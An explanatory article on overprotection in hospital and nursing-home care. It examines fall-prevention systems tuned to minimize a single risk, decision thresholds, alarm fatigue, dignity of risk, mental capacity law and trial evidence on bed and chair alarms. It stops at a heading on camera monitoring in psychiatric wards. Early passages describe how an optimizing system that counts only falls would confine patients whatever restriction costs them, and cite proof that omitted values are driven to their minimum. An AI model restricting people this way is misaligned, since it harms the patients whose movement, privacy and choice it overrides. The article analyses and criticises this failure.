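# Overprotection by care and safety AI that minimizes a single risk

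## How minimizing one risk leads to too much protection

Overprotection in care means restricting a person more than the reduction in harm justifies, given what the person loses by being restricted. It is an old worry in nursing and disability services, and it has taken new forms now that software predicts falls, watches patients through cameras and sensors, scores people for overdose risk and helps steer wheelchairs. Developers often train or tune these systems on a single risk measure, either the count or the probability of one harm, and managers often judge staff by the same measure. If it leaves out lost movement, privacy or choice, more restriction counts as better care even when the person is worse off.

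A woman of 82 on a hospital ward wants to walk to the toilet alone. Staff can let her go, or they can keep her in her bed or chair. The walk carries some danger. Unbeck, Sterner and colleagues (2026) found 714 falls in the records of 1,232 stays at a Swedish teaching hospital (*Characteristics and consequences of falls, and preventive interventions in hospitalised patients*). Where the notes gave an activity, nearly half of the falls happened in connection with a visit to the bathroom or toilet. The rate across the hospital departments in the study was 4.9 falls per 1,000 patient-days, and six in ten falls caused no documented harm.

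Suppose, for illustration, that her chance of an injurious fall is 0.4% a day if she walks freely, about twice what the Swedish figures imply for an average patient, and that confinement lowers it to 0.3%. If an injurious fall does her 100 units of harm and a day's confinement does 1, one such fall is as bad as a hundred days confined. Confinement then prevents an expected 0.1 units of harm a day (0.1% of 100) but causes 1, so she is 0.9 units worse off for each day in bed.

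A system built to minimize injurious falls confines her because that lowers her risk from 0.4% to 0.3%. It would do the same if a day's confinement did her 50 units of harm, or if confinement lowered the risk only to 0.399%. It would choose any restriction that lowers the risk over leaving her alone, and a harsher restriction over a milder one if the harsher one lowers the risk slightly more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective to maximize that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that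 value, the robot could trade a little of it for more of what the objective includes, so it would not have finished. They add that this end state need not be bad, since how much the person loses depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Real wards also stop well short of it because nurses object, relatives complain and the law sets limits. But the optimization still pushes the omitted attributes down, and on a ward these include walking, sleep and being left in peace.

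### The decision threshold

Medicine has had a rule for this kind of choice for half a century. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit its first derivation to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. The same pair extended it to the question of whether to test before treating in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and Charles Elkan derived the formula again for machine learning in 2001. It gives the decision threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which a clinician or a system should act:

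$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of needless action}}{\text{cost of needless action} + \text{cost of missed harm}}$$

Needless action here means confining the patient on a day when she would not have been injured in a fall even if left free. If staff leave her free on a day when she is injured in a fall, her loss from missed harm is the harm that confinement would have prevented, minus the harm it would have done.

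If confinement prevented every injurious fall, its net benefit on a day when she would have fallen would be 100 − 1 = 99 units, and the threshold would be 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. But confinement only lowers her risk from 0.4% to 0.3%, so it prevents a quarter of these falls. On a day when she would have fallen, it prevents 25 units of harm on average and causes 1. The net benefit is 24 units, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 24), or 4%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same figure more simply by dividing the harm of the treatment by the fraction of bad outcomes it prevents, here 0.01/0.25. Her actual risk of 0.4% is a tenth of that threshold.

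If the harm of needless action is set to zero, the numerator is zero and so is p*, however harmful a fall is. Anyone whose risk is above zero then qualifies for confinement, which on a hospital ward means every patient. A designer who leaves the harm of restriction out of the objective has in effect set the threshold to its lowest possible value.

Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and informed people disagree about this. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% estimated risk of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. The thresholds that clinicians in several countries considered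 possible ranged from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the weights should come from the medical consequences and may differ with the patient's preferences. They recommend evaluating models by net benefit, a measure that includes those weights.

Djulbegovic and colleagues include preference in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it relative to the disease. If the woman on the ward minds confinement twice as much as assumed, her threshold rises to 8%. If she minds it a tenth as much, the threshold drops to 0.4%, which equals her own risk, so the two options are equally good. No amount of data about falls could show how much she minds confinement.

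The formula also assumes that the estimated probability is right. Dominitz and Manski show that a threshold that is ideal when predictions are accurate can lead to bad decisions for patients when the prediction model is misspecified. Some engineers cap the risk and let the system pursue another goal under that cap. This avoids weighing risk against other goods, but someone must then decide how high to set the cap.

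### False alarms and alarm fatigue

Predictions of rare events produce far more false alarms than most people expect. For example, a fall alarm might make one prediction per patient per day on a ward where five of every 1,000 patient-days include a fall. If it alerts on 90% of patient-days with a fall (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 90% of those without one (its specificity), it would give 4.5 true alerts and 99.5 false alarms per 1,000 patient-days. Staff would answer about 21 alerts for each fall.

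The ratio gets worse when falls are rarer. *Evaluating Nursing Care Quality Through Inpatient Falls* counted 1.88 falls per 1,000 patient-days in Finnish acute hospitals. At that rate, the same device would call staff about 54 times per fall. An accuracy of 90% is also generous compared with existing tools. The Swedish hospital screened patients on admission with the Downton Fall Risk Index, a checklist of eleven risk factors. In the records that Unbeck and colleagues reviewed, the index had flagged 69% of the patients who went on to fall and 39% of those who did not.

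About 4.3% of days when the imagined device gives an alert include a fall, compared with 0.5% of all days. Since four in ten falls cause injury, the chance of an injurious fall on an alert day is roughly 1.7%. That is still below the 4% at which confining the patient starts to do more good than harm. But a nurse who offers an arm burdens the patient very little, so the offer may well be worthwhile at 1.7%. The alert's value to the patient therefore depends heavily on how staff respond, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

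A device tuned to miss nothing can leave patients less safe as well as more disturbed, because staff may stop responding to its alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications, many of which used the term without defining it. They provisionally defined alarm fatigue as the sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual loss of responsiveness that follow repeated exposure to frequent alarms or alarms that need no action. They link it to delayed and inadequate responses, and describe a "crying wolf" effect in which staff come to disregard even the alarm that signals a real emergency. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and earlier findings that more than 80% of alarms needed no clinical intervention.

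### Three causes of overprotection

Overprotection can result when a measure leaves out some harms, a problem that people in care work know well. For *Assessing Older Adults' Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, Usher and Stapleton (2022) held focus groups with 52 occupational therapists in Ireland, who said that their colleagues attend to physical risk because it is easier to measure. "We don't have any equation for psychological risk," one of them said. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia*, a review of research on hospital care, also found a predominant focus on physical risks such as falls and malnutrition. *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, which concerns rural nursing homes, gives a fuller list of what residents stand to lose, including autonomy, confidence, a sense of identity, friendships and income, none of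 which a count of falls would measure.

Another cause of overprotection is that some harms appear after the measuring period ends. *Nursing care for hospitalized older adults*, a review of fall prevention, reports that measures limiting mobility can lead to functional decline, longer stays and a higher risk of readmission. *Disentangling the complexity of mobility of older medical patients in routine practice*, a Danish ethnography, cites evidence that many older patients who lose function in hospital later face long-term dependency, repeated falls and a higher risk of death. Illness must explain some of this association, since the sickest patients also spend the most time in bed, but muscle loss could plausibly contribute.

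Even if falls are the only concern, the period over which they are counted matters. Ten days of confinement spare the woman on the ward an expected 0.01 injurious falls. If the weakness she takes home raises her daily risk by just 0.02 percentage points for the next three months, she can expect an extra 0.018. Confinement would then increase her expected total by 0.008, but the ward's figure would improve because it stops counting at discharge.

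Staff also restrict patients to avoid blame. They are blamed for injuries but seldom for restrictions, so restricting is safer for them, whatever it does to the patient. In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve nursing assistants in five nursing homes in Hunan, China. Most did not oppose letting residents do things for themselves, but they feared complaints from families, criticism from managers and deductions from their pay. One preferred bedridden residents "because at least there is no risk of them falling."

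Twelve interviews cannot establish how common the attitude is, but similar accounts come from very different health systems. In *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025) collected more than 600 staff surveys in Nova Scotia. Staff named fear of liability and a "hyperfocus on safety culture" among the main barriers. In *The provision of person-centred care for care home residents with stroke*, a relative described a parent who had walked into the home but whom staff now moved by wheelchair. Targets set higher up can add to the pressure. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* warns that "zero falls" goals may create a culture of fear in which nurses keep patients in bed. In the United States, Medicare does not reimburse hospitals for falls that cause injury, as King (2020) notes in *Perceptions of Care Among Older Adults Identified as Fall Risk*. Firms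 probably face a similar imbalance. The maker of an alarm can be sued over a missed fall, whereas a patient who spent a week in bed because of false alarms may never learn that she had reason to complain.

These causes need different fixes. Where a developer wrote the objective or set the threshold, leaving out the drawbacks of protection is a fault of the algorithm, and the developer can add them. Missing late harms is partly the algorithm's fault and partly the institution's, because the developer chooses how far ahead the model predicts, but only the hospital can arrange for someone to record what happens after discharge. Fear of blame is an institutional problem. A nurse who expects punishment for a fall will keep the patient in bed even when an alarm that accounts for every drawback is silent. In the accounts that Chen and colleagues collected, nursing assistants restricted residents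 although software played no part.

Shortages of time and services also explain some restriction, and a better objective would do little about them. The Hunan assistants often took over washing because it was quicker than letting people wash themselves. One of the Irish therapists described people who went into nursing homes, where they had round-the-clock care, because the health service could not provide seven hours of help a week at home.

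### Dignity of risk

The best-known argument against overprotection predates this technology. Robert Perske, who ran an association in Omaha, Nebraska, for people with intellectual disabilities, then called mentally retarded, visited services in Sweden and Denmark and described them in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972). Members of a Stockholm youth club had to find their own way to the clubroom in the city centre. After outings to unfamiliar districts, the leaders expected them to get home alone, asking strangers for directions if necessary. New institutions had spiral staircases, and in Örebro a young man with Down's syndrome worked a punch press that could have crushed his hand.

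Perske argued that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety" and that people with disabilities are owed a "fair and prudent share" of ordinary risk, in keeping with what they can do. He wrote that people develop partly by taking risks, that constant protection injures their sense of dignity, and that removing all risk lowers them in the eyes of others, who stop seeing that they can be brave or useful. He told of two teenage residents of an American institution who asked to join the search for a boy lost in freezing woods. Staff took some time to approve the request, and the two teenagers found him.

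The essay introduced dignity of risk, the idea that being allowed to take ordinary risks is part of being respected as a person. It offers little evidence. Perske reported what he saw on a study tour and gave no injury figures for the workshops, so a reader cannot tell how many people lost fingers because of the policy. His argument is also hard to fit into the arithmetic of units. One can count indignity as a further harm of confinement, which raises the threshold. Or one can read Perske as saying that the woman on the ward has a claim to walk to the toilet whatever the result of the calculation. The law in many countries takes something like the second view of people who can decide for themselves.

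### Capacity, consent and best interests

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. As one of the Irish therapists pointed out, someone who cannot manage her own tablets may still be able to choose who should manage them. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that she lacks it. If the woman on the ward has capacity, she may walk to the toilet against advice, and staff who want to confine her need her free and informed consent.

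A restrictive practice is any care measure that limits a person's movement, choice or privacy, and a restraint is one that limits movement. Restraints made up only 98 of the 1,933 fall-prevention measures that Unbeck and colleagues found in the Swedish hospital's records, and most were devices such as bedrails and belts. Six of the 714 falls happened while a patient was trying to get out of or over a restraint.

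The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decisions made for a person who lacks capacity to be in her best interests, which is a wider test than safety. Cheshire East Council's public guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, explains that the decision-maker should take account of the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and must consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the purpose just as well. A plan that only minimized falls would not meet this test. Irish law goes further and replaces best interests with the person's "will and preference".

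Practice lags behind these rules. The therapists in Usher and Stapleton's groups said that colleagues rarely questioned the capacity of an older patient who accepted her care plan. When she disagreed with her family or the professionals, the team began to doubt her capacity and tended to treat the disagreement as a sign of impairment. These are the therapists' recollections, and the study included no patients. But if they are accurate, care teams set aside the presumption of capacity in exactly the cases for which the law provides it.

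Under a 2014 ruling known as Cheshire West, a person was confined if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. If she lacked capacity to agree to her care arrangements, she could not validly consent to the confinement. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that approach on 2 June 2026 (*UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*). According to the summary by the barristers of 39 Essex Chambers (2026), a person without capacity to decide on her residence and care can now consent to what would otherwise be a deprivation of liberty, and her situation then falls outside Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to liberty.

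### When protection is too weak

Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that three charities that had intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". A resident who seems content may have given up objecting. If staff treat her contentment as consent, the institution may have less procedure to follow, but she loses the safeguards that come with a deprivation of liberty.

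Physical protection can also be too weak. The Finnish registry recorded 4,733 falls over two years, and about one in 45 caused major injury (90 falls) or death (15). The woman on the ward may have brittle bones, or take a blood thinner that would make a knock on the head cause bleeding. If an injurious fall would do her 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, then at her present risk of 0.4%, confinement would prevent as much harm as it causes. If the fall would do any more harm than that, confinement is the better choice. An advocate of dignity of risk who never asks what a fall would do to that patient makes the same kind of error as the system that counts only falls.

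Some people want more protection than staff think is good for them. Residents in the Hunan homes asked assistants to feed and dress them even though they could do part of this themselves, and some said they had paid for the service. One assistant spent a long time urging a man to walk instead of sitting in his wheelchair, but gave up when he got annoyed. Others may welcome being watched. A patient who once lay for hours on her bathroom floor at home, unable to reach a telephone, may ask for an alarm on the first night and sleep better for it. If she has capacity and understands what the alarm does, she has agreed to accept the false alerts.

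## Bed and chair alarms against falls

Alarms that alert staff when a patient gets up are among the most common devices for preventing falls in hospitals. In *Alarm with care*, Turner, McNett and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that 90–99% of American hospitals use them, and an audit of 59 nursing units in which 531 of 1,489 patients had an alarm switched on. In *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a review of 58 studies, Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026) report that whether a patient had an alarm depended on the unit's custom rather than the patient's risk factors.

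Critics of bed and chair alarms worry that patients lie still to avoid setting them off, and that staff come to treat getting out of bed as an emergency, even though the alarms don't physically restrain anyone. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether alarms prevent falls, but they have hardly studied whether alarms stop patients from walking.

### How the alarms work

The simplest alarm uses a thin pressure pad under the sheet or on the chair. When the patient's weight comes off the pad, the alarm sounds at the bedside, turns on a light outside the room or pages a nurse. A floor pad triggers when the patient steps on it. Many newer beds have sensors in the frame, often with three settings, so staff can choose to be alerted when the patient is restless, moves to the edge or has left the bed. Other systems use an infrared beam, a cord clipped to the patient's clothes or a motion sensor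 in a vest. With cameras, either a technician watches several video feeds and calls the ward, or software monitors for the movements that come before standing up and sends an alert.

Bed and chair alarms cannot hold a patient up, so someone has to reach the patient in time. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier Australian study in which staff took 65 seconds on average to respond if no nurse was already in the room, and 52% of activations were false. An unsteady patient can fall within a few seconds. A more sensitive setting gives staff more time but also causes more false alarms, which make them respond less urgently.

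The nurse who answers an alarm may walk the patient to the toilet or tell her to get back into bed, and this matters as much to the patient as how quickly the nurse arrives. Staff in one study described patients' frustration when alarms kept going off and nurses responded by "helicoptering and managing them". Stephen and colleagues also describe a "guilty unless proven innocent" policy, under which every patient had an active alarm until staff had assessed her as safe to walk alone. This policy is close to the zero threshold that follows from giving restriction no weight.

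Short staffing explains much of the use of bed and chair alarms. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice*, interviewed 551 staff from ten Australian health services, 451 of them nurses. One participant described confused patients on their first night, when the ward had too few people to watch them: "That's when you probably throw an alarm on." But an alarm is useful only if somebody is free to answer it, so the same shortage also makes alarms less effective. Staff also feared being blamed for a fall, and tended to treat an alarm as compulsory if it was listed on a risk assessment form.

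### Medicare's payment rule

American hospitals also have a financial reason to prevent falls. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays a hospital according to the patient's diagnosis group. It used to move a patient who suffered a serious injury on the ward into a higher-paying group, which covered the extra treatment. On 1 October 2008 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, stopped doing this for eight conditions that it believed hospitals could reasonably prevent, as The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, explains. Serious fall injuries were among them. Medicare still pays for the stay, so the hospital loses only the extra payment.

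Under a second scheme, the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for hospital-acquired conditions lose 1% of all their Medicare payments. According to *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, hip fractures from falls count towards the score, but most other major fall injuries, including skull fractures, do not. Neither scheme rewards hospitals when patients go home walking as well as when they arrived.

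Geriatricians objected to the policy early. In *Medicare nonpayment, hospital falls, and unintended consequences* (2009), Inouye, Brown and Tinetti pointed out that there was little evidence on how to prevent falls, and warned that it could work against the more important goal of getting patients moving. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017, Inouye, Growdon and Shorr criticized the "troubling underlying assumption" that keeping patients from moving reduces falls (quoted in ECRI's *Falls vs. Mobility*, 2017). They argued that fear of lawsuits and penalties had led hospitals to restrict movement with measures such as bed alarms, although many of these measures had not reduced injuries. Patients who stayed in bed lost strength, and might then be more likely to fall.

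Some of what happened after 2008 fits this account. A study led by Shorr, reported by Kaiser Health News and quoted on the legal blog Overlawyered, found that the odds of a nurse using a bed alarm rose 2.3 times after the rule. The rule may not be the only cause, because alarms were also becoming standard on new beds. Some nurses said they had begun to restrict patients' movement more.

There is also evidence against the claim that the rule made care harsher in every way. Shorr and colleagues found that the share of patients in physical restraints dropped from 1.6% to 0.6% over the seven years they observed, while falls declined only modestly. The Hospitalist took this as a sign that hospitals had not reduced falls by further restricting older patients. But a count of restraints does not include patients whom nurses keep in bed by telling them to wait for help that comes late.

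### What staying in bed does to older patients

Hospital patients spend over 95% of their time in bed, according to a 2009 estimate that Inouye and her co-authors cite in Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good*. *BOOSTing patient mobility and function on a general medical unit* reports that patients aged 70 and over start to lose the ability to look after themselves on their second day in hospital. Low mobility also predicts a move into a nursing home and death. The geriatrician Kenneth Covinsky found that a third of patients aged 70 and over leave hospital more disabled than when they arrived, according to a KFF Health News article republished by TribLive. He said Medicare's policy had created "a climate of fear".

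KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’* reports that older patients who took just 275 steps a day, perhaps ten trips across a ward room and back, had lower rates of readmission within 30 days. Illness probably explains part of the difference, as with other harms linked to bed rest.

Programmes that deliberately get patients moving provide better evidence. The Hospital Elder Life Program (HELP) uses staff and volunteers to prevent delirium, the sudden confusion that often affects older people in hospital. Patient Safety Solutions' *Mobility vs. Falls* (2017) summarizes a meta-analysis of 14 studies with more than 4,000 patients, most of which tested HELP or a version of it. The programmes lowered the odds of delirium by 53% and the odds of falling by 62%. In a study of HELP sites, nobody reported a fall while staff or volunteers were helping a patient move or walk. The programmes combine several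 measures, and preventing delirium itself prevents falls, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of walking. They do show that hospitals can encourage patients to move and still have fewer falls.

### What happened when researchers added or removed alarms

The first trial of a bed alarm, in 1993, had only 70 patients. It found no statistically significant effect, though nurses, patients and families liked the device. Shorr led a much larger trial, published in 2012, that covered 16 nursing units and 27,672 patients in one American hospital over 18 months. Half of the units received training and technical support to encourage alarm use. The others had alarms available, but nobody promoted them.

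The training increased alarm use: staff used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days in the first group and on fewer than 2 in the second. Yet the change in fall rates did not differ significantly between the groups (risk ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), and neither did injuries. Staff also did not restrain fewer patients, so alarms did not replace belts and vests as their supporters might have hoped. The confidence interval for falls includes both a useful benefit and considerable harm, and one hospital may not be typical.

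By the time of the next large trial, many wards relied on alarms, and Pu and colleagues studied what happened when staff used them less or not at all. They recruited 18 wards in Melbourne where at least 3% of patients had alarms. All the wards began with their usual practice. At the start of each following month, two randomly chosen wards switched, one to reduced use (below 3%) and the other to no alarms. The trial ran from April 2023 to January 2024 and covered 157,037 bed days.

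This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one option is worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. A committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals set the margin by majority vote at 2 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, or about 22 a year on a full 30-bed ward. Its members had discussed how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their expense, the staff time they take and their effects on patients, such as broken sleep. The margin therefore reflects the drawbacks of alarms as well as the protection they offer, which a plain count of falls does not. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (Haines, Botti and colleagues, 2021) explains that three consumer representatives had earlier helped to choose alarms as the practice to cut back, but the committee that set the margin consisted of staff.

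Reduced use passed the test, with an estimated increase of 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days and an upper confidence limit just below the margin (2.00 after rounding). Eliminating alarms did not pass. The estimated increase was 0.90 falls, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an increase larger than the committee was willing to accept. The trial did not show that removing every alarm caused falls, since the data were also compatible with a decrease.

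Several features of the trial weaken its favourable result. Staff could still use an alarm if they judged it essential. Wards meant to reduce alarms stayed within the target range in only 22 of 45 monthly observations, and wards meant to eliminate them had none in use in 29 of 45. Groups that receive similar care tend to have similar results, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Adjusted injury rates were also slightly higher in both groups assigned to cut alarms, by about 0.7 per 1,000 bed days, although chance could easily explain that. On the other hand, patients on the wards without alarms less often had a call bell or phone within reach, which could have caused some falls unrelated to alarms.

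The margin was also generous relative to the change in alarm use. In the group with reduced use, the share of patients with alarms fell by 7.6 percentage points, or 76 alarm-days per 1,000 bed days. For that reduction to cause 2 extra falls per 1,000 bed days, the alarms would have to have prevented about 26 falls per 1,000 alarm-days, over two and a half times the wards' average rate of 10. Alarms that prevented 5 falls per 1,000 days of use would be well worth considering for an individual patient, but this reduction in their use would have raised the wards' fall rate by only about 0.4, far too little for the trial to detect.

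Patients on wards that eliminated alarms said that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, but their overall sleep ratings and satisfaction with care did not improve. The 1,319 respondents did not include patients whose cognitive problems made them unable to take part, and those patients most often have alarms.

### The combined evidence

*Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, August 2026) combined the results of 56 publications. In the randomized trials, patients on wards with alarms had 0.93 times as many falls as those on wards without them (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.04). For falls with injury, the ratio was 1.00 (0.87 to 1.16). This larger body of evidence supports neither a reduction in falls nor the 20% increase that a 2020 review of only four randomized trials had concluded.

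In six of the 13 randomized comparisons in the meta-analysis, every patient in the alarm group had an alarm, and the results were consistent across trials. This partly answers the objection that too few patients in these trials had alarms for a benefit to show. At the upper end of the benefit, alarms would reduce falls by 17%. On the Melbourne wards, which had about 10 falls per 1,000 bed days, that would be 1.7 fewer, short of the 2 the committee required.

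For the woman of 82 who wants to walk to the toilet alone, injuries matter most. At the central estimate an alarm prevents none, so any annoyance outweighs its benefit. If it instead prevents 13% of injurious falls, the most favourable figure in the interval, it spares her an expected 0.05 units of harm a day (0.4% × 13% × 100), since her daily risk of an injurious fall was 0.4% and such a fall did her 100 units of harm. The alarm is then worth having only if a day with it bothers her less than a twentieth as much as a day's confinement. Some patients would say it bothers them less than that. Stroke survivors in one study thought constant observation was the best protection and an alarm the next best.

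Most of the randomized trials had a high risk of bias, often because researchers relied on staff to report falls. Haines and colleagues also included programmes that combined alarms with other measures, and assumed that the other measures made no difference. Only one study, which was non-randomized, focused on a dementia ward, and its results were more favourable but very uncertain. The research community is also small. Shorr co-authored the 2012 trial, the 2017 article, the Melbourne trial and the meta-analysis, though the reviewers made sure that nobody rated the quality of their own studies.

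### Why before-and-after studies look better

When Haines and colleagues added the non-randomized studies, alarms appeared to reduce falls. Most of these studies compare falls on the same wards before and after alarms were introduced. A hospital may introduce alarms after several months with unusually many falls, in which case falls would probably have declined anyway. Staff who know managers are watching the results may also take more care, or report fewer falls.

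Prospective registration, in which researchers publicly record what they will measure before they collect the data, was the feature most consistently linked to less favourable results. Seven of the 13 randomized comparisons were registered this way, but only one of the 48 others was. Fall ratios were about a third higher in registered studies, so alarms appeared less effective. Randomization alone did not give the same protection against overly favourable results.

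Researchers who haven't set an end date in advance can stop a study when the results look good. Haines and colleagues looked for signs of this in studies that reported fall rates over time. In unregistered studies, the last few fall rates recorded with alarms in use were unusually low, and the injury rates were lower still. They found no such pattern in registered trials. It would be odd for alarms to have become more effective in the final months only in unregistered studies, though it is possible. Earlier simulations suggested that letting researchers choose the length of each period can raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 27%.

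Publication bias makes the problem worse. A hospital may present its results at a conference if falls drop after it buys cameras, but never write them up if falls stay the same. The analysis showed signs of this bias, with small studies and conference abstracts reporting larger benefits.

All this matters most for the newest systems, because 22 of the 23 comparisons of video-based alarms were not randomized. Emory, the university hospital system in Atlanta, expanded its AI fall alerts in 2026 after a favourable pilot. The number of falls in a pilot could drop just as much if the alerts did nothing, so a drop is weak evidence unless the hospital also tracked similar wards without the alerts over the same months and fixed the length of the comparison beforehand.

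Software might still do better than a pressure pad. Pu and colleagues suggest that other sensors could give different results if they brought staff to the bedside sooner without adding false alarms. That would be worth testing in a registered trial with a comparison group. The trial could also record how often patients got up, since a camera that can detect patients leaving their beds can also count how often they do.

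### Whether alarms stop patients walking

The evidence that alarms do little or nothing to prevent falls is much stronger than the direct evidence that they reduce walking. Pu and colleagues did not measure how much patients walked. Their closest measure was a count of new pressure injuries, which Haines, Botti and colleagues had included in the trial's protocol because alarms might keep patients in bed longer. New pressure injuries did not differ significantly between the groups.

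Studies of patient outcomes have not found much effect either. *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry et al., 2023) notes that bed and chair alarms did not change patients' fear of falling, ability to carry out daily activities, or length of hospital stay. If alarms kept many people in bed, we would expect at least one of these to change. But the studies could easily have missed small effects, especially where few patients had alarms.

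The evidence that alarms restrict people therefore comes mainly from what patients say. Surveys tend to show that patients find alarms comfortable and unobtrusive, but Stephen and colleagues found that in interviews they spoke more often of feeling offended, restricted or under surveillance than of feeling reassured. Surveys with fixed answers may miss these feelings, and people in a hospital bed may be reluctant to criticize their care. In a small nursing-home pilot of an alarm strapped to the thigh, six residents (13%) asked staff to remove it because it limited their unsupervised movement. Just one of the 58 studies included only people with cognitive impairment.

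Hospitals also often use alarms without patients' full consent. Some patients assumed they had to accept an alarm because it was hospital policy, and nurses seldom told patients that they had come to the bedside because of the alarm. Staff respected some refusals and overrode others. A few patients set off the alarm on purpose because it brought a nurse faster than the call bell.

### When an alarm counts as a restraint

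American nursing homes adopted alarms partly because a 1987 federal law discouraged physical restraints and alarms seemed a safer alternative. Alarms spread widely, and in homes that later set out to remove them, between 21% and 75% of residents had one. Managers at those homes had come to think that staff waited for an alarm to sound instead of learning when each resident was likely to need the toilet.

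In 2017 CMS began to discourage widespread use of these devices, which its guidance calls position change alarms. An audible bed or chair alarm may be a restraint if the resident "is afraid to move to avoid setting off the ...", as quoted by Overlawyered. An inspector therefore has to find out whether the particular resident is afraid to move. The same kind of alarm can be a restraint for a resident who lies still all night to keep it quiet, but not for one who forgets the pad and gets up whenever she likes.

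This test is sensible because it considers the effect on the person, but it is hard to apply to a resident with advanced dementia who cannot explain why she stays still. It also depends on her knowing about the alarm. A silent alarm that pages a nurse would frighten fewer people, but a nurse who comes whenever the resident sits up can keep her in bed just as effectively, and the resident may never learn that an alarm is the reason.

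People disagree about whether alarms are a restraint. In one study that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, 30% of patients and relatives considered them one, compared with 21% of staff. In a Dutch study only 18% of staff did, and they used alarms in addition to physical restraints, not in place of them. Some homes that openly debated the matter with residents and families described falls as "less important than taking people's freedom away". These homes told staff in their policies that they need not fear blame if someone fell without an alarm.

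Hospital staff have seldom had that assurance. CMS warns nursing homes that an alarm may be a restraint, but its payment rules penalize hospitals for fall injuries and so give them a reason to use more alarms. Unlike nursing home residents, hospital patients are often acutely ill and stay only for days, so nurses have little time to learn their habits. But the noise of an alarm can frighten an 82-year-old as much on a hospital ward as in a nursing home.

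### Counting walking as well as falls

Growdon, Shorr and Inouye proposed that hospitals measure mobility alongside falls. Fall prevention teams would become mobility teams that help patients walk, and hospitals would count patients' steps with small motion sensors called accelerometers. The three also wanted Medicare to adopt quality measures that reward movement, and hospitals to adjust their fall figures to account for the benefits of movement.

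Adjusting for walking time can change which ward looks safer. In an invented example, patients on one ward walk for 10 minutes a day and have 4 falls per 1,000 patient-days, while patients on another walk for 40 minutes and have 5. The first ward is safer by the usual measure. But if all the falls happen while patients are walking, the first has 2.4 falls per 100 hours of walking and the second has 0.75. A hospital needs both measures, because looking only at falls per hour of walking could lead it to overlook that the more active ward still has more falls, some of which will injure people.

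Hospitals would have to choose their sensors carefully. *Validation of Two Activity Monitors in Slow and Fast Walking Hospitalized Patients* cites evidence that one widely used monitor counts steps reliably in healthy young people walking at 0.9 metres per second or more. Many frail patients walk more slowly, and the ward would get no credit for helping them if the sensor missed their steps.

Some ways to get people moving cost little. *Accelerometry assessed physical activity of older adults hospitalized with acute medical illness* found that patients were most active around mealtimes, and suggests serving meals in a common room instead of in bed. Relatives and volunteers could help patients who are well enough to walk. A step target would do harm, though, if managers punished nurses for missing it. Nurses might then press patients to walk when they are in pain or exhausted and have good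 reason to stay in bed that day.

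## Cameras and vital-sign sensors in psychiatric bedrooms

A bed alarm detects only that a patient has got up. On many psychiatric wards in England, a camera in the bedroom can also locate the patient, measure her pulse and breathing, and alert staff if she stays in the bathroom for a long time. The main system is Oxevision, made by Oxehealth. In 2025 the company renamed both itself and the product LIO, according to the National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a mental health network led by service users. Most people in the dispute still call the system Oxevision.

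Critics say the system protects patients both too much and too little. Patients lose the one fairly private place they have on the ward, and if staff look at a screen instead of visiting, a patient in danger may wait longer for help than without the camera. In Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), campaigners who have used these services argue that video surveillance has no place in mental health care.

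### How Oxevision works

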